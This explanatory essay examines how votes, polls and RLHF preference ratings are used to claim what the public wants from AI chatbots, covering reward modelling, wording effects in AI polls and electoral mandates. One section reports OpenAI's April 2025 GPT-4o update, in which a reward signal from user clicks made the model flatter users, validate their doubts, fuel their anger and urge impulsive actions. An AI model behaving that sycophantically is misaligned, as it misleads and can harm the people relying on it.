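# What votes, polls and ratings can show about how a public wants AI to behave

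## From a public signal to a claim about what people want

Companies that build AI systems and the legislators who regulate those companies often defend a choice about how a system behaves by saying that the public wants it. The system is usually a chatbot running on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. The behavior can be almost anything a chatbot might do, from declining to give a political opinion to alerting a parent when a teenager talks about self-harm. The evidence is typically an aggregate signal, which is a total, share or average that summarizes many people's answers or choices, such as a vote count, a poll result or a mean rating.

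Aggregate signals tend to be coarse, meaning that they leave out information their users need. A vote count doesn't record voters' reasons, their second choices or how much they cared. Even a very coarse signal justifies some conclusions, however. It justifies a conclusion if the conclusion follows from the signal together with assumptions that somebody has stated and can defend. Judging a claim about the public therefore requires finding the assumptions it needs, which the person making the claim may never have written down.

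### Three routes from the public to a model

Public signals reach a model through law, written guidelines and training. Parental alerts are an example of the legal route. On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 1119, a chatbot law. It requires a chatbot's operator to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans. Californians had elected the governor and the legislators but did not vote on the alert rule itself.

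A ballot measure would have been more direct, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media, a children's safety advocacy group, had planned rival ones. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's would also have banned children from accessing some AI systems. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two organisations were backing a single text, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*. Voters therefore lost the chance to choose between the two versions. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, arguing in part that companies responsible for harms should not write the rules that govern them.

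Elections can also change AI law when voters are mainly concerned with other issues. Democrats won control of the US Congress in November 2026, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, played a part in key races. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quoted the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose respondents put AI last among the things that drove their vote, at one per cent. Both reports are consistent with Hashim's (2026) view, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local contests, but that those votes will decide AI policy. So an election's effect on AI policy is a poor guide to how much it reveals about what voters want from AI.

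Polls and panels influence AI behaviour mostly through documents that developers write. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes as a public account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI uses the Spec as a framework for training, evaluation and governance, and revises it partly in response to public feedback. O’Leary's *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026) summarises the Spec's rules for users under 18, which forbid romantic engagement and the encouragement of emotional dependence. OpenAI has also surveyed the public about the Spec, in a study published as *Collective alignment* (2025). In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gave public input a larger role. They collected it on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned it into a "constitution",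 a list of principles in ordinary language, and trained a model to follow the list.

On both routes, someone decides what the public's signal means before it affects the model. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public could have a say at many more points, including whether to build a system at all, which data to train it on and what to train it for. They write that a small number of people currently make many of those choices centrally.

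### How training on ratings works

Ratings are used during training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that a learned scoring function predicts people will prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describe this process and relate AI training to voting theory.

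A comparison begins with a prompt and two responses from a language model. A person, called an annotator, picks the better response, often by a criterion the developer supplies, such as helpfulness. For example, a fifteen-year-old might describe thoughts of self-harm and ask the assistant to keep them private. Both responses give the number of a crisis line, but response A promises to tell nobody, while response B explains that a parent will hear about the conversation. If 70 of 100 annotators pick B, its win rate against A, meaning the share of annotators who prefer it, is 70 per cent.

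Engineers next fit a reward model, the scoring function that predicts which responses people will prefer. It gives each response a number *r*. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two such scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(B \succ A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

B has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73 per cent when it leads by one point, and 88 per cent when it leads by two. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing.

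Fitting runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. Each recorded choice adds a penalty to a running total:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

The penalty is small when the chosen response already scores much higher and large when it scores lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty. With 70 choices for B and 30 for A, the total is smallest when the Bradley–Terry formula gives B exactly a 70 per cent chance of being chosen, which requires B to lead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The reward model is typically a neural network, so it can also score responses that no annotator has seen, and developers rely heavily on this. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the scores have to carry over from the judged responses and collected prompts to new ones, and from the sampled annotators to a much wider population.

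In the last stage engineers train the language model against the reward model. They treat the language model as a policy, π, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. Training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, π<sub>base</sub>, measured by KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. If training found the exact optimum, each response's new probability would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*<sup>βr</sup>.

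Suppose the original model was equally likely to give A or B, and ignore all other responses. With β = 1 the trained model gives B 70 per cent of the time, the same as the annotators' split. With β = 2 it gives B 84 per cent of the time, and with β = 5 nearly 99 per cent. At β = 5 the assistant tells almost every such teenager that a parent will hear, although the annotators are still split 70–30. The developer has to choose β, because the split doesn't determine which value is right.

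Written guidelines can enter the same training process through constitutional AI, the method that *Collective Constitutional AI* adapted. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model first revises its own responses to fit principles drawn from the constitution. A language model then takes the annotator's place. It receives two responses and some of the principles, and engineers use the probability it assigns to each response as training data for the reward model. People have their say when the principles are written, and the language model makes the comparisons after that.

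### Preferences, intensities and rules

A person's preferences are their ranking of options by how much they want them. AI researchers also use the word for what an annotator clicked, which may not match that ranking. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, calls this the inversion problem and gives the example of a smart pantry. The pantry's software records that a user takes Doritos whenever they are there and infers that the user prefers them, when the user might prefer healthier food but give in to what is on the shelf. Similarly, annotators get tired during long sessions, and their choices may shift with their mood or with the examples they have just seen.

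Intensity is how much a person cares about getting one option rather than another. A choice between A and B records which option a person prefers but not the intensity of that preference, so an annotator who picked B but hardly cared counts as much as one who would be appalled by A. The lead of 0.85 points in the example doesn't measure intensity either, because it is the same 70 per cent expressed on a different scale.

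An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. In plurality voting, for example, everybody names a favourite, and the option named most often wins. RLHF also contains an aggregation rule, which turns the choices of many annotators into one set of scores.

### The chain from signal to claim

An argument from a vote, a poll or a set of ratings to the conclusion "the public wants chatbots to alert parents, so chatbots should" has to bridge up to six gaps.

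1. Question and respondents: people may have answered a different question, or the wrong people may have answered it, as when somebody cites the 40 of 41 local contests that Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, counted against data centres as evidence about how a chatbot should talk.
2. Whole and parts: a voter can approve a package for the sake of its time limits while disliking its parental alerts.
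3. Totals and persons: 60 per cent support in a population that is two-thirds parents and one-third teenagers is compatible with 80 per cent support among the parents and 20 per cent among the teenagers.
4. Many rankings and one: with three or more options, reasonable aggregation rules can disagree about the same ballots, and Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters and three options in which each option comes first under one of three well-known rules.
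5. Counts and intensities: 55 people with a faint preference for alerts outvote 45 who believe that alerts would stop them from ever asking for help.
6. Evidence and authority: even a perfect record of what people want leaves open whether a company or a legislature may act on it, since the behaviour may affect people who had no say or override a right that a majority cannot waive for others.

Few claims depend on all six links. A poll with a single yes-or-no question about parental alerts has no package of issues to separate and no third option that could make the rules give different results. But a claim fails if any link it depends on fails, however strong the others are. Large numbers often distract people from this. Collecting a million ratings instead of a thousand reduces the random error in who happened to answer, which is one part of the first link, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen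 question or justify the step from evidence to authority.

### Three meanings of "collective will"

A claim about what the public wants may mean any of three things, and a criticism that defeats it in one sense may be irrelevant in another.

One is a fact that exists before anybody measures it, such as the share of Californian adults who would say yes to a given question this week. A survey can miss that share by a few points or by many. Standard RLHF makes a much stronger assumption, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as a ground-truth reward function that human choices reflect apart from some noise. This is sensible for questions with a correct answer, such as which of two responses gets the date of a treaty right, and a good deal of research suggests that pooled votes from diverse people find the truth more reliably. It is far less sensible for the teenager's request. If 70 out of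 100 choices favour B, the annotators could all be torn in the same way, each with a 70 per cent chance of picking B, or 70 of them could always pick B and 30 always pick A. The Bradley–Terry fit returns the same 0.85 either way, although the torn group arguably has a shared view to estimate and the split group has a disagreement that estimation can't settle.

"Collective will" can also mean the product of a procedure, just as an election has a winner only once there are rules for counting votes. Halpern and colleagues read reward modelling this way wherever annotators really disagree, because fitting one score per response then sets a trade-off between people's values, whether or not the engineers intended to. On this reading, the questions to ask are whether the rule was fair and who chose it, and it makes little sense to ask whether the result is accurate. This seems the right reading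 for most disputes about an assistant's behaviour, because they are mostly about values and because people's answers depend on the options they are given.

The sceptical meaning is that the collective will is a fiction, because a public is many people and has no single mind. Impossibility theorems in voting theory give this view some support, as does the work that Bachmann and colleagues review, in which collective values are malleable and depend on context. Still, if 95 per cent of people put the same option first, nearly any ordinary rule will choose it, and "the public wants it" is fair shorthand. But the fiction does appear in practice. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* opens its findings with the words "The People of the State of California find and declare", followed by a statement that any use of AI by children must be safe and must let parents monitor and limit it. This wording is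 a convention of legal drafting, written before any Californian had voted on the text, so it is not evidence of what Californians want.

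## Checking what people were asked and who answered

What people were asked and who answered is the first thing to check, and the easiest. Anyone who can find the questionnaire can write down the exact question, the options people could pick, who decided on those options and who replied, and then write the claim underneath. Many claims about what the public wants from AI look weaker next to the question they are based on.

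### OpenAI's 80 per cent

OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec is a good test case because the company described its method and listed its limits. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language, and they didn't have to read the Spec. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI picked because people might disagree about the ideal reply, and ranked four responses to each one. OpenAI generated three of the responses to cover a realistic range of opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants also gave reasons for their rankings, and they scored and wrote rubrics, which are short criteria for grading a response.

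OpenAI then instructed a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same four responses by applying the Spec, and called it the Model Spec Ranker. On average, people agreed with the Ranker about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI summarised this by saying that participants "largely agree with the Spec".

Participants were asked only which of four replies to a given prompt they preferred. The 80 per cent measures how closely their rankings resembled a language model's, not the share of people who approve of the Spec or the share of its rules that people accept. Someone who would strongly object to one rule if they read it could still match the Ranker on every prompt that the rule doesn't affect.

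Whether 80 per cent agreement is high depends on how much agreement chance would produce, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't define agreement. If OpenAI compared the order of each pair of responses, chance would give 50 per cent, because two random rankings of four responses agree on three of the six pairs on average. If it compared only first choices, chance would give 25 per cent.

Even if the 80 per cent figure did count pairs, it could arise in at least two ways. People might split 80–20 on every pair, with the Ranker always matching the majority, in which case no single ranking could match people more often. Or everyone might rank the responses identically, with the Ranker reversing a fifth of the pairs, and everyone would consider those reversals wrong. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often participants agreed with each other. Two participants picked at random would agree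 on 68 per cent of pairs in the first case (0.8² + 0.2²) and on all of them in the second.

OpenAI warns that the Ranker's earlier training on data about human preferences probably affects how it interprets the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec. Running the Ranker again without the Spec, or with a version that reverses its contested rules, would help test this. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would be poor evidence about the Spec.

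The average also combines topics with very different levels of agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, the sort of topics where a developer most needs to know what people think.

The options also limit what participants can express. A ranking of four responses can't show that a participant disliked all of them. If two replies to the teenager who mentions self-harm promise secrecy and two announce an alert to a parent, participants can't ask for a fifth in which the assistant asks the teenager which adult they would trust. OpenAI adds that people judged each behaviour in isolation. They could favour allowing erotica, for example, without having to think about children's safety or emotional reliance.

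Participants had to read English, and people in Japan or Chile who can do so probably differ from their neighbours in education. OpenAI accepts that this requirement introduced selection bias. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points, so sampling noise is the smallest of the study's problems. The study supports the modest claim that these participants' rankings of these responses resembled GPT-5's reading of the Spec, more so on honesty than on politics. The result was still useful to OpenAI, which looked for the disagreements and changed some of the Spec's wording because of them.

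Even when participants can write their own options, the organisers still control the question. Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise, with OpenAI as a "committed audience", in which 1,000 Americans ranked statements and could submit their own. Every statement had to complete a sentence about "making AI safe for the public". Participants ranked worries about overbearing regulation lowest, and the organisers' first finding was that people want regulation. That may be true, but the opening of the sentence presupposed that AI needs making safe, and anyone whose main worry was heavy-handed government had to fit it into a sentence about safety.

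### Wording effects and made-up opinions

Survey researchers have known for more than eighty years that a question's wording can change the answers. Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941) compared two versions of a question put to similar samples of Americans. When asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62 per cent said it should not, but when asked whether it should forbid them, only 46 per cent said it should. Both answers amount to a ban, so the sixteen-point gap came from the choice of verb. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the gap again in the 1970s. The usual explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher, so people without a firm view are reluctant to agree to it.

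Philip Converse concluded in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many people answered survey questions without having a real opinion. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65 per cent took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. If everybody either had a fixed opinion or tossed a coin, only 30 per cent had fixed opinions, because half of the other 70 per cent would have taken the same side twice by chance.

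That arithmetic is crude, and Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than from respondents who had no real opinions. Under either explanation, one person's answer in a single poll is weak evidence of what that person thinks.

People will give opinions about things that don't exist. George Bishop and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), asked residents of the Cincinnati area about repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which the researchers had invented. About a third agreed or disagreed. When interviewers began by asking people whether they had an opinion, the share fell to roughly a tenth or less.

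Letting people say they have no opinion makes a large difference in AI polling. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, the polling company Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. The government got 30 per cent and Anthropic 14 per cent, while 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Had everyone chosen a side in the same ratio, the result would have been 68 to 32. A newspaper could then have reported that two-thirds of Americans trust the government over the AI company, when fewer than half had a view. In the same release, 89 per cent supported making companies disclose safety-test results. People can want the results published without knowing who should judge them, but only the question about trust offered a no-opinion option.

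### How many Americans want to pause AI?

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest demonstration of how wording affects answers about AI, because the same people judged the same proposal twice. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. The ban won by 63 per cent to 17 when the alternative was no regulation, but lost by 66 to 21 when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

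So a campaigner for a ban could correctly report 63 per cent support, and an opponent 21 per cent, from the same people on the same two days. The institute thinks the larger figure mainly reflects people rejecting the unregulated alternative. That seems right, since people preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8.

The same survey contains a third possible headline. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, reports that 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Since 66 per cent preferred standards to a ban, at least 48 per cent must have given both answers (82 + 66 − 100). The two answers can be consistent, because the statement covers only AI smarter than humans and the standards on offer included preventing AI from evading human control. But the format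 also encourages agreement, because respondents see a single statement with no alternative and no mention of downsides, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts in front of them.

The institute says that its central questions presented the counterargument to regulation. In several of them, respondents did read that critics feared red tape or slower innovation, but the three match-ups between standards, a ban and no regulation contain no such warning. The option with standards mentions stopping bioweapons and loss of control, but no drawbacks. The option without regulation puts all responsibility for illegal activity on users. An opponent of regulation would have worded both options differently.

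Other pollsters have asked about a pause. In summer 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67 per cent favoured a pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Verasight first told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the idea. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, put support for an immediate pause at 64 per cent in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

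| Pollster | What respondents could choose | Chose a pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Support or oppose a pause until AI is proved safe, as one of several approaches to rate | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
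| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down or one of two other options | 30% |

Support for a pause is near two-thirds when it is the only option offered or the alternative is no regulation, and at most 30 per cent when people can choose a milder restriction. The questions differ in other ways, and more than a year separates the first from the last, so the alternatives may not explain the whole gap. The two AI Policy Institute questions avoid those problems, and their results are still 42 points apart. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, also fits this pattern: Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

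The Future of Life Institute's respondents could support as many approaches as they liked. Besides the 64 per cent who supported a pause, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37 per cent supported both. In the full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52 per cent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support in this group, so some of them must have supported both. People who rate each item separately don't have to choose between them, so their answers show which ideas sound good to them.

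Those respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI. It covered the enormous benefits proponents expect, the extreme risks critics fear, and the view of many researchers that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. Explaining an unfamiliar subject is sensible and probably reduces the number of answers from people who have no real opinion. But the results then describe what Americans think just after reading that description, which may differ from what they thought before.

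A headline can leave out all of this. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) refers to a bill in Congress that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. Before repeating the figure, a reader would want to know how the pollster described the bill and what other answers voters could choose.

Whether a majority appears to oppose local data centres also depends on the question asked. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people about new data centres in their area and found 49 per cent opposed, 21 per cent in favour and 30 per cent neutral. The AI Policy Institute, which offered no neutral option, found that 57 per cent supported a local ban if the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38 per cent supported one if the data centre came with safety standards.

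Attaching a reason to an option changes what people are choosing. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71 per cent gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, against 17 per cent for giving developers freedom to innovate. The Fox News question tied rivalry with other countries to speed, while the AI Policy Institute's tied it to restriction, so the Fox News result need not mean that voters were indifferent to competition with China.

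Some findings hold up much better. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February, with 16 per cent not sure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an October report on a later poll, put it at 64 per cent. The three answers it reported add up to 99 per cent, which leaves almost no room for people who were unsure. "About right" and "too slow" together came to 35 per cent, against 21 per cent at Pew. People who would have said "not sure" seem to have picked one of those two answers, although opinion may also have moved between the polls.

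Support for binding safety rules is similarly robust. It ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across the AI Policy Institute's eight versions of the question. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", a wording that includes a cost. In a University of Maryland survey (2025), majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still favoured five regulatory proposals. The claim that most Americans want mandatory safety rules for advanced AI is therefore well supported, but the claim that most want a pause is incomplete without specifying what the pause would replace. Neither claim is much of a guide to how Americans want a chatbot to talk to a teenager.

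### When errors cancel and when they don't

In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued, against Converse, that public opinion can be stable and meaningful even though most individual answers are not. They accepted that a person's answers vary from one interview to the next, since a recent news story, a passing mood or a misheard word can shift an answer either way. But they argued that each person also has a long-term preference around which the answers vary. If the shifts are independent of each other, they nearly cancel out in the average over a large sample, leaving the average of people's long-term preferences.

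Page and Shapiro supported this with half a century of American polls. Of more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice in the same words, more than half showed no significant change in opinion. Where opinion did move, it usually moved in an understandable direction after real events. If most answers were only noise, or if the public were as fickle as its individual members seem to be, repeated questions should have produced erratic results.

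The argument has a simple mathematical form. Write the average answer of *n* people as

$$\bar{y}=\mu+b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

Here μ is the average of people's long-term preferences, *e<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s random error, and *b* is an error that everybody shares. The last term shrinks as the sample grows. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, its typical size is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 people and 0.16 with 100,000. But *b* stays the same size however many people answer.

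On yes-or-no questions, even perfectly random errors don't cancel completely. Suppose 30 per cent of a public have a settled opinion on parental alerts and the other 70 per cent answer by tossing a coin. Among those with an opinion, 45 per cent favour alerts. The poll finds 48.5 per cent in favour (13.5 points from people with an opinion and 35 from the coin-tossers). It correctly shows a majority against alerts, but shrinks that side's lead from ten points to three. Page and Shapiro's argument still largely holds, provided that people without an opinion split evenly between yes and no.

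Suppose the wording slightly favours alerts, so that 60 per cent of the coin-tossers say yes. The poll then finds 55.5 per cent in favour, and the majority has flipped although nobody with a settled opinion has changed their mind. Polling a million people would produce the same 55.5 per cent with a tiny margin of error.

Page and Shapiro knew that people could share the same errors, and they took seriously the possibility that leaders and the media mislead the public as a whole. Larry Bartels later tried to measure such errors in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). Using surveys from six US presidential elections, he estimated how people would have voted if they had been fully informed. Adding up the votes reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and smaller errors than that have decided elections.

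Wording errors are shared almost by definition, because everyone in the sample reads the same words. Anything else that affects respondents systematically also produces shared error. *Aggregation* gives the example of doctors, whose prescribing changes over the day as they tire. Averaging over many tired doctors gives a good estimate of what tired doctors prescribe, but it doesn't remove the effect of tiredness. Recruitment is another source of shared error. The AI Policy Institute's respondents came from opt-in online panels, and people who join such panels may differ in outlook from people who don't. Weighting by age, education, past vote and similar characteristics may correct some of that difference, but the poll's 4.2-point margin of error doesn't cover any that remains.

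A good way to remove a shared error is to ask the same question again and look at the change. If the error *b* is equal in both polls, it cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Quinnipiac poll in April 2025 found that 44 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good. In September 2026 Quinnipiac found 53 per cent. Someone could object to the wording, and so doubt either figure, but the nine-point rise is much harder to dismiss.

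### A thumbs-up as an answer

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's replies would probably make a poor survey. Users aren't asked a specific question, so a thumbs-up may mean that the reply was correct, kind or funny, or it may just mean "thanks". The company chose the options, which are up, down or no rating. The respondents are whoever felt strongly enough to click or did so out of habit.

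In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training for the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable responses.

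A new signal can change which reply scores higher, depending on how much weight it gets. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.8 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal gets 30 per cent of the total weight, the candid reply wins by 0.35 to 0.24. At 40 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.32 to 0.30, even though the users' ratings are the same in both cases. OpenAI can't say exactly how much of the real change came from the clicks, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

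Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' signals and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the old version.

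The users had said they liked the replies, and at the time they probably did. OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model would be good for them, which is a different question and takes longer to answer. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that no single default could suit all 500 million weekly users.

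*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, June 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey had asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should consistently show and anything they didn't want to see. The researchers coded 49 per cent of the answers as asking for truthfulness, and no other value reached a quarter.

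Even this open question influenced the answers. It suggested that people might want different behaviour for professional help and for storytelling, and those two settings turned up in the responses. People also answered with whatever was at the top of their minds. The 51 per cent who didn't mention truthfulness presumably don't want falsehoods; some may have taken accuracy for granted. Respondents who did ask for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. Two people coding the same answers also often disagreed about which values those answers contained. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

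The researchers then checked a random sample of 50 conversations that PRISM participants had held with language models. Twelve of the responses they examined made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the response with the most errors. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that it can happen in a population whose most common request was for the truth.

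Those users may have missed the errors, since most of the false statements were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book credited to a real author. Their clicks record which reply looked better to them, given what they knew, and don't show that they prefer errors. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct replies as propaganda.

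A plausible falsehood is plausible to most people, so it tends to mislead them towards the same reply. Adding more clicks from people who can't spot the error just trains the reward model more firmly to score the wrong reply higher. Page and Shapiro's argument would apply if users made these mistakes independently, with as many misled towards one reply as towards the other. Many clicks would then still point towards the truth.

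## Reading policy wishes from an election result

Unlike a poll, which has a questionnaire that anyone can check, a ballot for a congressional race only lists candidates, so anyone who wants to know what the voters meant has to infer it. Many people did so within days of the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, declared that Democrats had a mandate to rein in the companies building the most advanced AI. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, wrote that the result "showed us clearly how voters feel about AI". Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails on AI.

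Others disagreed. Hashim wrote that this had not been "the AI election". Mills reported that Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in several states, was wary of treating some places' opposition to data centres as a national mandate. The two sides mostly agreed about who had won and by how much, but not about whether there was a mandate, meaning that voters chose the winner because of a policy and want the winner to carry it out.

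### Dahl's four-part theory

In two Harvard lectures, *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988), the political scientist Robert Dahl traced such claims back to Andrew Jackson. Jackson vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832 and won re-election that year with the bank as the main issue. Even some opponents privately took the result as popular approval of the veto. Woodrow Wilson later gave the theory behind these claims its standard form by arguing that only the president speaks for the whole nation.

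Dahl reduced the theory to four statements about a presidential election:

1. It gives the winner legal authority.
2. It shows which candidate the largest group of voters preferred.
3. It also shows that a clear majority preferred the winner because of the winner's policies, and want the winner to pursue them.
4. Since those policies reflect what the majority wants, they should prevail when the president and Congress disagree.

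Nobody seriously disputes the first two. The third is a claim about why millions of people voted as they did, which the votes alone can't establish. The fourth fails if the third is false. Suppose 54 of 100 voters choose a candidate who promises to make chatbots alert parents when a teenager mentions self-harm. The count would be 54 to 46 whether all 54 wanted the alerts, or only six did and the other 48 voted on petrol prices, with half of those 48 disliking the alerts.

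Dahl took much of this from Stanley Kelley's *Interpreting Elections* (1983), which states the theory in more detail. In Kelley's version, the message from voters must be plain to everyone, specific enough to act on, and based on stable views held by more than a bare majority. Except in emergencies, governments also shouldn't make major changes that voters have had no chance to consider at an election. That last condition would severely limit AI regulation. If a company released a chatbot with a new ability in January, Congress would have to wait almost two years for an election before regulating it.

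### What surveys showed about earlier landslides

On election night in 1980, the incoming vice-president, George H. W. Bush, called Ronald Reagan's victory a mandate for peace, freedom and prosperity, among other things. Dahl pointed out that Reagan had won 50.9 per cent of the vote. Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives won just over half of the vote on the same day, so each party could have claimed a mandate. Kelley analysed the surveys and found that many of Reagan's voters were more interested in voting against Jimmy Carter than for Reagan, and that there was no great shift towards conservatism that could explain the result.

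Landslides test the theory better than narrow wins do, because it requires more than a bare majority. Lyndon Johnson won about 61 per cent of the vote in 1964, and Richard Nixon won about the same in 1972. Kelley looked at what survey respondents said they liked about the candidates and parties. Large majorities of the people who cared about the issues supported some of the winners' major policies, but no more than 21 per cent of respondents cited any one of these policies as a reason to like the winner or his party.

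That figure is a share of all respondents, including those who voted for the loser. If the sample voted as the country did and everyone who cited the policy voted for the winner, about a third of the winner's voters cited it (21 ÷ 61). People who answer in their own words mention whatever comes to mind, so many more may have approved of the policy. Different people can also cite different policies, so a majority might have voted on policy of some kind. Even so, the evidence doesn't support Johnson's and Nixon's claims that voters had chosen them for particular programmes.

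Kelley left open the possibility of mandates. He argued that sample surveys had again made it possible to sort out voters' intentions, in reply to some critics who had said nobody could do so even in principle. On this view, the election decides the winner, and we can learn from surveys why people voted as they did.

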